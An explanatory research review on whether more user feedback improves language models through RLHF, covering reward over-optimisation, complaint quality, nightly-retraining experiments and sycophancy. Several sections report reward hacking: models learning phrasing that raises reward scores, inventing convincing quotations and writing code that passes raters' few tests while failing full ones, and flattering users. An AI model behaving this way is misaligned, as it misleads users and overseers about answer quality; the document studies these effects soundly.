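Larger models gained less. With a reward model of 32 billion parameters, the average gain on reasoning tests fell from 4.4% for the smallest model to 1.9% for the largest. This may be partly because a stronger model has fewer mistakes left to correct, and partly because a fixed reward model can't recognise those that remain. Hou and colleagues suspect that inaccurate rewards are the cause. The results date from 2024 and cover one family of models, and developers have changed their methods a lot since then.

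ByteDance ran a much larger test, described in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers started with a million prompts and added about five million new ones, but the larger set brought no improvement. Test scores peaked at around 3,500 training steps and then declined.

To find out why, the researchers looked at the rewards for the new prompts. Their reward model compared each answer with a reference answer and gave 0.5 if the two were equally good. About 90% of the new prompts scored above 0.5, but when they read the answers, many of the high-scoring ones were worse than the reference. The high scores therefore didn't show that the model had little left to learn from these prompts. The model had picked up phrasing that raised the score, and the most severe cases of this had the highest scores.

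So Shen and colleagues kept only the lowest-scoring 10% of the five million new prompts. They added these half a million prompts to the original million and began training with code and mathematics, where answers are easier to check. For their larger model, of about 150 billion parameters, ratings by human evaluators rose from 64.4 with the original million alone to 67.6. This was a better result than adding all five million had produced. Results got worse when they kept the lowest-scoring 20% or 50% instead.

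Both experiments added queries without adding human judgments, so the reward model stayed the same. Under those conditions, more traffic seems to help very little after an early gain. The experiments don't show what happens when the extra users also supply labels that improve the reward model.

### When a higher score means a worse answer

The ByteDance model's high-scoring bad answers are an example of reward over-optimisation, in which training raises the reward model's score so far that the quality it is supposed to measure falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, worked out how this depends on the amount of training. Because human labels would have cost too much, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of humans and treated its "gold" scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons, trained smaller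 reward models on those labels, and tracked the gold score while optimising answers against the smaller models.

They measured optimisation by how far the model had drifted from its starting point. The logarithm in RLHF's drift penalty, averaged over the model's answers, is the KL divergence, and d is its square root. If the developer simply generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the gold score follows

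$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

and if it uses reinforcement learning, the gold score follows

$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here α reflects how much the optimisation improves quality at first, and β reflects how quickly the reward model's errors outweigh that improvement. In both cases, true quality rises and then falls while the measured reward keeps increasing.

The table applies the first formula to two imaginary reward models, both with α = 1. For best-of-n selection, d depends only on n.

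| Answers to choose from | d | True gain, β = 0.2 | True gain, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 | 1.04 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 | 1.54 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 1.25 | 1.84 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 | 2.16 |

With the worse reward model, choosing among 60,000 answers gives a poorer result than choosing among 1,000, but with the better one the extra choice still helps. The main reason to want more feedback is that it lets a developer optimise harder before results get worse.

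Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation, although they found no simple formula for the effect. Below about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. Above that, all of them improved with more data, and larger ones generally improved faster. Training on the same comparisons four times instead of once made no difference, while four times as many new comparisons helped substantially. That is a point in favour of growing use, since old labels couldn't replace new ones.

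In their experiments, the usual safeguard, a penalty on drift, worked no better than stopping the training early, though they warn that this may depend on their settings. Dropping the reward model doesn't avoid the problem either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods such as DPO, which don't train a separate reward model.

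### What more comparisons buy

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply the formula for data that was missing in 2022. Their idea is that feedback helps a model choose among answers it could already have given. Suppose the quality of those answers follows a bell curve. The best of 10 random answers is then on average 1.54 standard deviations better than a typical one, the best of 100 is 2.51 better, and the best of 1,000 is 3.24 better. Each tenfold increase adds less than the one before. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so even perfect use of them can't beat picking the best of those. The possible gain, in standard deviations, is roughly

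$$\sqrt{2\,\min(d^2,\ \ln M)}$$

Improvement is limited by the smaller of two quantities, the number of comparisons and how far the developer lets the model drift. Extra comparisons don't help if the model can drift only a little. When there are few comparisons, letting the model drift further only fits it to the reward model's errors.

In the experiment, a reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the preferences, and much smaller reward models learned from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gold score closely followed the square root of ln M, where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest model, this curve had an R² of 0.992 (1 would be a perfect fit), compared with 0.571 for a straight line in M. The curve has no ceiling, but repeating the improvement seen between 600 and 300,000 comparisons would take about 1.2 billion.

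The pattern held with noisy labels, even in a version where 33.6% of them were wrong. In this set-up, errors are most likely when two answers are almost equally good, so a mistake usually does little harm. If the errors were random, the labels should be worth only about a ninth as many correct ones.

The experiment may make real feedback look better than it is, for two reasons. The extra comparisons always came with new prompts, at 300 comparisons per prompt, whereas real users' prompts often repeat. A single reward model with consistent preferences also stood in for the users. In addition, Aouad and colleagues selected and reweighted existing answers without training a language model on the rewards.

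The most encouraging evidence comes from people's votes on Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs of answers from the network, counting the answer with more net votes as the better one. On tests that hide a factual error or an irrelevant passage in a well-written answer, models of every size kept making fewer mistakes as the data grew. On tests of mathematics, code and knowledge, the largest model improved steadily, while the smallest did not improve. A developer with a large enough model can therefore still benefit from more comparisons after the first ten million.

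More data didn't improve the reward models' scores on tests of subjective preference, partly because the models gradually stopped favouring long answers while many of the human and AI judges used in the tests still liked them. The lack of improvement on these tests may therefore even be a good sign.

Stack Exchange votes differ from ratings in a chat window, though, because voters can read competing answers side by side and comments often point out faults. When Wang and colleagues trained on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums, Stack Exchange gave clearly better results than Reddit or Quora. So the best argument for collecting more feedback depends on votes from a part of the public archive that people are abandoning for chatbots.

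Careful selection of feedback can also substitute for model size. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million preference pairs from public collections and kept 26 million. Paid human annotators, who could run code and search the web, verified a small part. Language models then used those verdicts as examples to label more pairs, concentrating on cases that resembled the reward model's mistakes. The smallest reward model, with 0.6 billion parameters, averaged 70.9 over seven tests, close to the 71.6 of an earlier one with 70 billion. A version with 8 billion reached 79.3. Liu and colleagues credit both the scale of the data and its selection.

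### What search engines gained from more clicks

The same question arose much earlier for search engines. A click on the third result is implicit feedback, and an engine with more users collects more clicks.

*How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues, 2022) reports the kind of experiment that is missing for chatbots. The researchers kept a small search engine's algorithm fixed and varied how much user data it could use. With enough data, its results were about as good as Google's. The remaining difference came from less popular searches, on which a small engine has few clicks to learn from.

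Older data seem to matter less. When pressure from policymakers led search engines to change how long they kept their logs, Chiou and Tucker used the changes as a natural experiment. In *Search Engines and Data Retention* (2017), they report little evidence that shorter storage made searches less accurate. This fits the other result if an engine quickly collects new clicks on common searches to replace the old ones. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2025), Allcott, Castillo and colleagues combined a field experiment on people's choice of search engine with Microsoft's internal data. They estimate that giving Microsoft access to Google's clicks and queries would change market shares only slightly. But market share measures quality only indirectly, because people often stay with a familiar engine even when a rival is as good.

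The comparison with search suggests that extra demand improves a language model mainly on rare requests. But it may understate how much feedback on one request helps with others. Clicks on one search are most useful for that same search, whereas feedback used to train a reward model can also improve how it judges answers to other requests. Wang and colleagues found that a reward model trained only on votes from Stack Exchange's mathematics board judged general answers about as well as one trained on votes from the whole network.

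In other respects, the comparison with search engines is too optimistic. Someone searching sees several results and can leave a bad page for a better one, while a chatbot user usually sees one answer. Clicks only help a search engine rank pages that other people have written, so the search studies don't show how useful clicks would be if those people stopped writing.

### Does the saturating curve fit?

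Nettasinghe and Zhao assume that the monthly benefit of feedback is proportional to Q/(Q + Q_half), where Q is query volume. They cite *The future of open human feedback* (Don-Yehiya, Burtenshaw and colleagues, 2025) for this, but that paper discusses how people's feedback is collected and shared and does not measure this curve.

The nearest thing to a measured version comes from reinforcement learning on mathematics. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted

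$$R = R_0 + (A-R_0)\,\frac{1}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

where R is the share of problems solved, R₀ its starting value, A the ceiling and C the computing power used so far. With B = 1, the fraction is C/(C + C_mid), exactly the shape that Nettasinghe and Zhao assume. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours of processor time correctly predicted the results up to 100,000 hours.

But the model kept working through the same set of about 53,000 problems, and an automatic check marked its answers, so more computing power did not mean feedback from more people. The ceiling also depended on the method. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61 with no new data.

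Even for computing power, the levelling-off is hard to establish. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that it typically appears only late in training, and that a logarithmic curve, which never levels off, fits the observed range about as well as a saturating curve. Between a quarter of Q_half and four times Q_half, the logarithmic curve 0.5 + 0.225 ln(Q/Q_half) stays within about 0.012 of the saturating curve. At a hundred times Q_half, the saturating curve has reached 0.99 and the logarithmic curve 1.54.

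Aouad and colleagues covered a wider range but didn't test a saturating curve. Their logarithmic curve fit well, but that doesn't rule out saturation. By a rough calculation, a logarithmic curve would match a saturating curve with an R² of about 0.98 if the saturating curve's midpoint were in the middle of their range. There is good evidence that additional human judgments bring diminishing returns, but not that they eventually stop helping. Improvement does level off when developers add prompts without changing the reward model.

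The equation's treatment of time is more doubtful. Q is a monthly flow of queries, and while it continues, feedback closes the same fraction of the remaining gap to perfect skill each month. At the high feedback rate and 1,000 queries a month, this alone would halve the gap about every eight months. If improvement instead depends on the total number of comparisons collected, as in Aouad and colleagues' experiment, a steady flow brings about as much improvement between months 10 and 100 as between months 1 and 10. Demand would then have to grow ever faster for the model to keep improving at the same rate.

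None of these studies estimates Q_half. Nettasinghe and Zhao chose its values by hand, mostly 5,000, and there is probably no single true value. If half of the possible benefit takes 10,000 clean labels a month, a service needs 62.5 million queries a month to get the equivalent when one answer in a thousand gets a rating and 30% of the ratings are wrong at random. A service that extracts a label from 17% of messages, with 10% of the labels wrong, needs about 92,000 queries a month.

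## How good is the feedback that heavy use supplies?

Having many labels from users' messages helps only if most of the labels are right. Researchers disagree on whether the content of ordinary complaints improves a model.

### Do complaints help, or do AI judges miss the improvement?

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, tested whether a model can learn more from the content of a complaint than from the fact that someone complained. They collected conversations in which a user had objected to an answer, and had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, write a new one, either using only the user's request or also using the first answer and the complaint. They then trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to imitate the new answers. For comparison, they did the same with randomly chosen conversations.

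GPT-4 graded the trained models on MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions, and on WildBench, whose requests are long and complex. The table gives the scores after training on 20,000 WildChat conversations.

| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1 | 3.1 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Random conversations, complaint not used | 6.2 | 6.0 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
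| Conversations with a complaint, complaint not used | 6.4 | 5.8 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Conversations with a complaint, complaint used | 6.9 | 6.3 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the users' complaints improved results on the short questions but worsened them on the long ones. On WildBench, random conversations worked better than those in which users had complained. Results were similar with conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models, except that the complaints helped only one of the two models on the short questions.

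Liu and colleagues suggest that users often complain about missing things they forgot to ask for, such as axis labels on a graph. A model trained on these complaints learns to guess at unstated wishes, which is useful when a request is vague but can be harmful when a long request already specifies everything.

Poor detection of complaints may also have weakened the result, because GPT-4o-mini had to find the complaints before it could use them. In conversations that the researchers had labelled by hand, it found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and only 61% of the messages it flagged contained any.

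Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that feedback does help and that the usual evaluation hides the benefit. They took 1,000 real complaints and had two models revise each criticised answer, once with the complaint and once without it. An AI judge then checked whether the revision had dealt with the complaint. The larger model, Gemini 3 Flash, succeeded in 89% of cases with the complaint and 70% without it. The smaller model, Qwen3-8B, succeeded in 53% and 26%, respectively.

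But when the judge compared the two revisions without seeing the complaint, it usually preferred the one written without feedback. For the larger model, it preferred that revision in 55% of cases and the one written with feedback in 33%. In the 215 cases where only the revision with feedback had fixed the problem, the judge chose that revision 34% of the time.

The researchers also used four methods to plant errors in 500 good answers, so that they knew what was wrong with each one. For example, they removed the condition from a database command that should delete inactive accounts, so that it would delete every account. The larger model repaired 86% of these errors without feedback and 96% with it. When only the revision with feedback had repaired the error, the judge chose it just 55% of the time. Revisions without feedback tended to change tone and formatting, which the judge seems to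 have rewarded. As the judge, Gemini 3 Flash was also less accurate on errors that it couldn't fix without help. AI judges may therefore miss the very corrections that developers most need people for.

The planted errors are the strongest evidence in this reply, because human reviewers largely agreed with the automatic check on them. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.81. For the real complaints it was only 0.24, on 63 cases, so the figures of 89% and 70% are shaky. The check also scores revisions on whether they did what the user wanted, which favours the version that had seen the user's message. A revision that follows a user's mistaken "correction" of a right answer therefore counts as a success.

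A biased judge doesn't fully explain the results on WildBench either. Nobody had complained about those questions, so GPT-4 had no requested fix to overlook, and it also graded the short questions, on which complaints helped. GPT-4 may have given more weight to polish on long questions whose answers it couldn't check, but no one has tested this. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect their finding to hold in training, although they trained no model.

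The two studies are compatible if a complaint is useful for repairing one answer but less reliable for improving answers to other people. A cook who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should have been vegan has a fair complaint, but a developer shouldn't make every pasta recipe vegan because of it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had an AI model decide which complaints would matter to anyone else with the same question, and it accepted 47.9%. A human reviewer agreed with 86% of a sample of its decisions. If 47.9% of the 170,000 complaints in a million follow-up messages met that test, about 81,000 would be of general use.

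### 127 models learning on the job

Both studies used a fixed collection of conversations. A live service may retrain repeatedly, so a model that learns a bad habit one day produces the attempts it learns from the next day. Kongsilp's experiment with nightly training tested this in 127 runs, most lasting two weeks and a few lasting a year.

In the main setting, a model with 0.6 billion parameters handled 30 shopping requests a day. For each, it searched a simulated shop of 1,000 products and bought one. A simulated customer reacted to each attempt. A judge selected the attempts worth learning from, and the model trained on them overnight. An exam of 50 other shopping tasks, scored from 0 to 100, tracked its progress. An untrained model scored about 13.

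The experiments compared several kinds of judge. One had access to the true outcome, which no real service has. In other runs, the model judged its own work, with or without the customer's words. Another judge received a plain-spoken customer's verdict in a form it could not misread. The last was a separate model, called a reader here, that was given the request and the customer's reaction but not the attempt. The reader didn't change during a run, so the learning model couldn't influence how its work was graded. Kongsilp built three versions of the reader.

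| Who chose the lessons | Customers | Average score on day 14 | Average score later |
|---|---|---|---|
| True outcome | plain-spoken | 63 | 61 after a year (one separate run) |
| The model itself | plain-spoken | 27 | |
| The model itself, after hearing the customer | plain-spoken | 23 | 5 after a year (separate runs) |
| Customer's verdict, read without error | plain-spoken | 42 | |
| Nobody (no training) | plain-spoken | 14 | |
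| First reader | plain-spoken | 40 | |
| Second reader | realistic | 23 | |
| Third reader | realistic | 45 | 15 after 60 days |

Models trained on their own judgments learned almost as fast as those trained on true outcomes, then lost most of their gains. Those that judged without the customer's words averaged 55 after a week, and all of them scored lower a week later. In the year-long runs, models that also received the customer's words peaked at 52 around the sixth day, then declined and never recovered. Changing how the models stored what they learned didn't prevent the decline.

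The first reader did better with very little data. It accepted at most seven attempts per run in two weeks, compared with about 250 when the true outcome was used, yet four of its five models scored between 34 and 59. A few correct examples were enough, at least on a simple task with customers who said what they thought.

### When customers are polite

Kongsilp then made the customers behave more like people, who may be vague, settle for second best or give up politely. Three of the five models with the second reader fell to a score of 3 or less after a single night. Each had trained on one to three attempts in which it bought nothing and the customer thanked it for trying, then left. The reader gave one of these thank-you messages 100 out of 100, with 92% confidence.

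The third reader first filters out any message that isn't a clear verdict on the result. It misread 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints as success, compared with 15.8% for the second reader. Four of the five models trained with it scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, close to the models trained on true outcomes. The fifth learned from one polite give-up on the first night and never recovered.

Because of this caution, the third reader accepted only about two attempts a day as lessons, while the true outcome supplied about twenty. By day 60, the four good models had fallen to between 9 and 22, even though at most 10% of their lessons were failures. The scarcity of lessons could explain the decline, although the models with the first reader had even fewer and kept their gains for two weeks. Kongsilp leaves the cause open and proposes limiting a model trained on true outcomes to two lessons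 a day to see whether it declines too.

### When customers can't see the result

In the last experiment, the models worked in customer service for an airline and a shop. They had to change bookings and orders in a database that the customer couldn't see. One customer asked the model to cancel all their upcoming flights. The model didn't cancel them, but the customer replied that this was perfect and thanked it. The reader scored the reply 100, with 99% confidence.

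The reader had understood the customer correctly, but the customer, though sincere, was mistaken. Only 89 of the 444 conversations the reader accepted had succeeded, so 80% of the training examples were failures for which the customer had expressed thanks. Over 30 days, the share of exam tasks completed by the larger models, which had 1.7 billion parameters, fell from 23% to 4%.

Misplaced thanks did not cause all of this fall, because even models trained on true outcomes dropped from 23% to 13%. They learned mostly from airline tasks, where they had most of their successes. They got better at those tasks but much worse at telephone support, which they were tested on but had not practised. With only three models in each group, the difference between 4% and 13% could be chance. The airline tasks give a clearer comparison because both groups practised them. On those tasks, models trained on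 true outcomes rose from 28% to 35%, while those trained on customers' reactions fell from 25% to 2%.

Kongsilp also compared 97 of the two-week shopping runs. Models with a larger share of failures among their lessons tended to have lower final scores, with a rank correlation of −0.81 (−1 would be a perfect inverse ranking). This figure exaggerates the effect of bad lessons, because a model that has already collapsed produces only failures to learn from. Without the runs trained on true outcomes, the correlation weakens to −0.61.

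The first night offers better evidence, since all the models started at about the same level. Of the 20 shopping models that had a reader, seven trained on at least one failure that night, and six of those seven ended with a score of 3 or less. Twelve of the other 13 ended at 28 or above, and the remaining one had never accepted a lesson.

These results have serious limits. All the customers were simulated, and Kongsilp designed the ones in the shop. The third reader's labelling guide included a message almost identical to one that had fooled the second reader, so its success with those customers was unsurprising. The shopping models mainly learned to complete a purchase, which they did on 19% of exam tasks before training and 99% after two weeks of training on true outcomes, and a "collapsed" model was one that had stopped buying. The models were tiny, most comparisons used three to five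 runs, and the work has a single author, whose company funded it.

A commercial service can train on thousands of labels at a time, so one polite customer wouldn't make it collapse. But more customers would not have helped with the airline database, because none of them could see it.

### Who reacts?

Users may differ in what they notice and in how readily they respond. Suppose 1,000 people receive the Python code that loses the order of a list, and 300 notice the fault. If one in ten of each group reacts, the developer gets 30 complaints and 70 thank-yous, so most respondents approve of the faulty code. If those who notice are three times as likely to react, there are 90 complaints and 70 thank-yous, so most respondents correctly reject it. Having ten times as many users would multiply all these numbers by ten, but the same side would have the majority in each case.

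Complaints far outnumber praise in WildChat, which is mildly encouraging because it suggests that people who see a problem are fairly likely to say so. But we can't tell from chat logs how many users overlooked a problem or how much any of them knew about the subject. Someone who knows enough to spot the Python fault may find it quicker to fix the code than to complain.

Liu and colleagues examined the requests that preceded praise. Among WildChat users, praise tended to follow clear and demanding requests, which suggests that the answers were good. On Chatbot Arena, it tended to follow poor requests. Many of these users were trying to get the model to do something harmful, and praised it when it complied. Praise can therefore mean different things on different services. Complaints look somewhat more trustworthy, since few of them were about refusals, which made up less than 3% of the answers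 in both collections.

Some people also give false feedback on purpose, to push a model toward answers that serve their own interests.

### Wrong answers that look right

Training a model on approval can also make its errors harder for users to spot. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by having people judge a model's output from before and after RLHF. In one task, the model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer, and raters had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In the other, they had ten minutes to check a program and could run their own tests on it. The raters were experienced readers and programming students, and they earned more for correct decisions.

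RLHF raised raters' approval of the answers by 6 to 14 percentage points but made the answers hardly more correct. The table shows how often raters accepted wrong answers to questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, judgments by raters without a time limit | 41% | 65% |
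| Passages, preferences of Chatbot Arena users | 47% | 70% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 30% | 48% |

The models had become better at persuading. On the passages, they invented more convincing quotations and kept their arguments consistent. For the programs, the researchers had seen that people usually test only a few simple inputs, and they modelled the reward on that habit. The trained model wrote tangled programs that passed the raters' own tests but failed the full set of tests. Raters spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones, so lack of effort doesn't explain the result.

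In the first of the three cases, raters' overall error rate rose from 43% to 58%. That is worse than tossing a coin, so collecting more judgments would no longer have helped on a typical question.

When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the models for correct answers, the answers improved and misled raters far less often, so the problem was the reward, not reinforcement learning itself. These were small models from 2023, and current models make fewer errors on similar tasks. But current models also take on longer tasks, and few chatbot users will spend ten minutes checking an answer without being paid.

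### Does relying on AI weaken the ability to judge it?

In Nettasinghe and Zhao's equations, people ask more when they know less. If using AI also leaves people knowing less, users could give the most feedback when they are least able to give it well. Several recent experiments have tested whether people do worse without AI after having used it.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with a Python library they didn't know. Half of them, chosen at random, had an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to a summary by Anthropic, the company behind Claude, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill a user most needs to give useful feedback on it. Within the AI group, those who asked for explanations or thought the concepts through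 averaged between 65% and 86%, while those who left the thinking to the AI averaged between 24% and 39%. People chose how to use the assistant, however, so the more capable ones may have chosen better approaches.

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a small web game. Some had an agent that edited their code. Others had a chatbot that offered only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The agent's users finished faster and produced more accurate code, but understood much less of it. They knew this but still preferred the agent because it was quick and easy. So training the agent on their ratings would make it more convenient, but not easier to check.

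People's basic arithmetic can also suffer after they use AI, at least for a few minutes. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, asked people to solve fraction problems. They gave some participants an AI assistant, then removed it without warning. On the last three problems, those who had used AI solved 57% and the others 74%. This comparison was flawed because the researchers excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, and the AI had helped weak participants pass that test. A second experiment with 585 people avoided the flaw and found a smaller difference, 71% against 77%. The loss was concentrated among those who said they had mostly taken answers directly from the AI. They solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%.

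*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test of judgment itself. Over four weeks, 67 people sorted real news items from fake ones, discussed them with a chatbot, and then judged new items alone. The chatbot raised their accuracy by 21 percentage points while they used it. But their accuracy on the new items was 15 points lower in the last session than in the first, almost entirely because they missed more fakes.

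This may not be a loss of skill, because participants' accuracy at the start of each session, before they used the chatbot, fell by only 7 points, which could be chance. They may instead have been tired by the end of a session, or have got used to relying on the chatbot. Everyone in the study used it, so there is no comparison with people who judged news for a month without it.

Studies of longer use are less rigorous. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), a review of this research, cites data from hospitals where doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the hospitals introduced AI and 22.4% afterward. Other things may have changed over the same period. The review also mentions an experiment that found no later loss, and concludes that the evidence doesn't yet establish a lasting decline.

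Programmers report such a decline themselves. In a survey described in *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 64.2% named loss of skill as a problem, and the same share named weaker understanding of AI-written code. However, only 44.5% mostly or completely trusted such code without changes, so many remain wary. An AI developer can't solve the problem just by listening to senior users, since *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) reports that seniority does not reliably make people competent at working with AI.

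Heavy users could also be weaker judges for reasons other than AI. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes an experiment with logic puzzles in which people could ask an AI for help. Those who asked went on to solve 3.42 items a minute without it, while those who hadn't asked solved 3.86. AI may have slowed them down, or slower people may have been more inclined to ask. Either way, the people who supply most of the feedback are less skilled than average, so the cause makes little difference to the quality of the feedback.

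### More labels from weaker judges

With the usual settings of Nettasinghe and Zhao's equations, a fall in average human skill from 20 to 10 raises query volume by 65%. No one has measured how the accuracy of feedback would change, but as an invented example, the share of correct labels might fall from 70% to 60% at the same time. If the errors are random, each label is then worth a quarter as much, by the label-noise formula. Even with 65% more queries, the feedback as a whole is worth about 41% of its former value.

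This danger is plausible but has not been observed. Much of the growth in demand may come from skilled people who use AI to work faster and who notice when a program doesn't run. Kongsilp recommends trusting a user's verdict only where the user could check the result. That would keep much of the feedback on code but exclude most feedback on medical or legal questions, where people may not find out for months, if ever, whether the answer was right.

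## What does a model learn when it is rewarded for pleasing users?

A thumbs-up records how a user felt while reading an answer. Training on thumbs-ups strengthens whatever made users feel that way, which may be that the answer was right, but may also be that it was cheerful or agreed with them. Sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests, is a natural result of training on approval. OpenAI has seen it happen in a service with 500 million weekly users.

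### A mistake that people like

Suppose people planning to open a bakery ask a chatbot to check their budgets, and all of them have left out the rent. One answer calls the plan excellent. Another says bluntly that the bakery would lose money. The flattering answer gets a thumbs-up from 60% of the people who rate it, compared with 50% for the blunt one.

With 25 ratings of each answer, the right one has about a one-in-five chance of coming out ahead by luck. With 1,000 ratings of each, the chance falls to about three in a million. As with other errors that users share, more ratings make the developer more likely to reward the wrong answer.

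Training then magnifies the difference. A classifier trained on these ratings scores each answer by its log-odds of a thumbs-up, giving the flattering answer ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405 and the blunt one zero. If RLHF's drift penalty λ is 0.1, that gap can multiply the odds of flattery by about 58, or e^(0.405/0.1). A model that flattered the bakers in 20% of its answers before this training would then do so in 94%.

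Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved the general version of this. Their result amounts to

$$\frac{p_{\text{after}}}{1-p_{\text{after}}} = \frac{p_{\text{before}}}{1-p_{\text{before}}}\times\frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

where p is the share of answers that endorse a user's false belief. m₁ is the average of $e^{r/\lambda}$ over the starting model's endorsing answers, m₀ is the same average over its correcting ones, and r is the reward. Training increases sycophancy whenever m₁ is larger than m₀. Because of the exponential, a few flattering answers with very high scores can outweigh many with low ones. The starting point matters too. A model that flattered the bakers in only one answer in a thousand would end up at about 5%, so a model that is sure of its facts is better protected.

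Shapira and colleagues tested how often rewards favour agreement by adding a wrong suggestion from the user to factual questions. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each question and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for 30–40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers made agreement more common on those questions and rarer on the rest, so preference training pushes toward the truth on most questions of this kind. Even so, a model trained with RLHF agreed with users' mistakes more often overall than it had before that training.

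Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who asked the question judges the answer, since someone with a mistaken belief will tend to like answers that agree with it. They didn't test this. If it is true, demand-driven feedback would be especially prone to the bias, because it always comes from the people who asked the questions. InstructGPT's labelers, by contrast, mostly judged answers to other people's prompts.

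*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that no amount of preference data can eliminate sycophancy, because asking people which of two answers is better doesn't separate agreement from quality. That seems right about collecting more replies to the same question, but developers could ask people something else, such as whether a particular claim is true.

### Do people really prefer flattery?

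The 60% in the bakery example is invented, but there is experimental evidence that people like being told they are right. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 804 people read about a dispute where Reddit users had found the narrator at fault, then saw an AI answer that either took the narrator's side or didn't. In another experiment, 800 other people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had made sycophantic or not.

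In both experiments, people rated the sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. In the live chats, they were 25% more convinced that they had been in the right and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. According to Lee (2026), in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*, the study appeared in *Science* in March 2026 and had 2,405 participants.

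A difference of 9% is not large, but the bakery example shows that training needs only a small one. There is no definitive answer to who is at fault in a quarrel, but Cheng and colleagues also compared 11 widely used models with the judgment of Reddit users. In 2,000 disputes where those users had blamed the writer, the models on average told the writer they were not at fault 51% of the time. It is unclear how much of this came from training on approval rather than from the text in the models' training data.

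### Meta trains a chatbot to earn hearts

People who use the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a message to add a heart. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report what happened when Meta used these hearts as a reward. Users put hearts on only about 0.1% of messages. The researchers chose hearts partly because they correlated with user retention. When the share of first-day messages with a heart was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-ups.

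The researchers trained a classifier on a million examples to predict whether a message would get a heart, raising the share of hearted messages to 10% so that it had enough of them to learn from. They then used it to score ten versions of Meta's model on the same 10,000 prompts. The average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in hearts that those versions received from live users. The classifier was very good at predicting what people would like but poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, and the researchers expected it to be useful only for tone and style.

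Next, they trained a model with 70 billion parameters on three rewards. Two came from paid annotators' judgments of helpfulness and safety, weighted 0.7 and 0.3. The third was the predicted chance of a heart, weighted 0, 0.1 or 0.3 to produce three versions of the model. Meta randomly assigned users to the versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | Hearts weighted 0 | Hearts weighted 0.1 | Hearts weighted 0.3 |
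|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million messages | about 1,000 | about 1,097 | about 1,280 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose by 9.7% with the smaller weight and 28% with the larger. The first figure is barely distinguishable from chance, with a 95% interval from 0.7% to 18.7%, but the second is solid. Han and colleagues put the loss of helpfulness at 4% and 16%, but these percentages don't mean much because a reward model's scores have no natural zero. The larger loss, from 1.53 to 1.28, means annotators would prefer the original model's answer about 56% of the time, by the formula that converts score gaps into probabilities. That loss is modest but may affect a great many answers, while the gain was 280 hearts per million messages.

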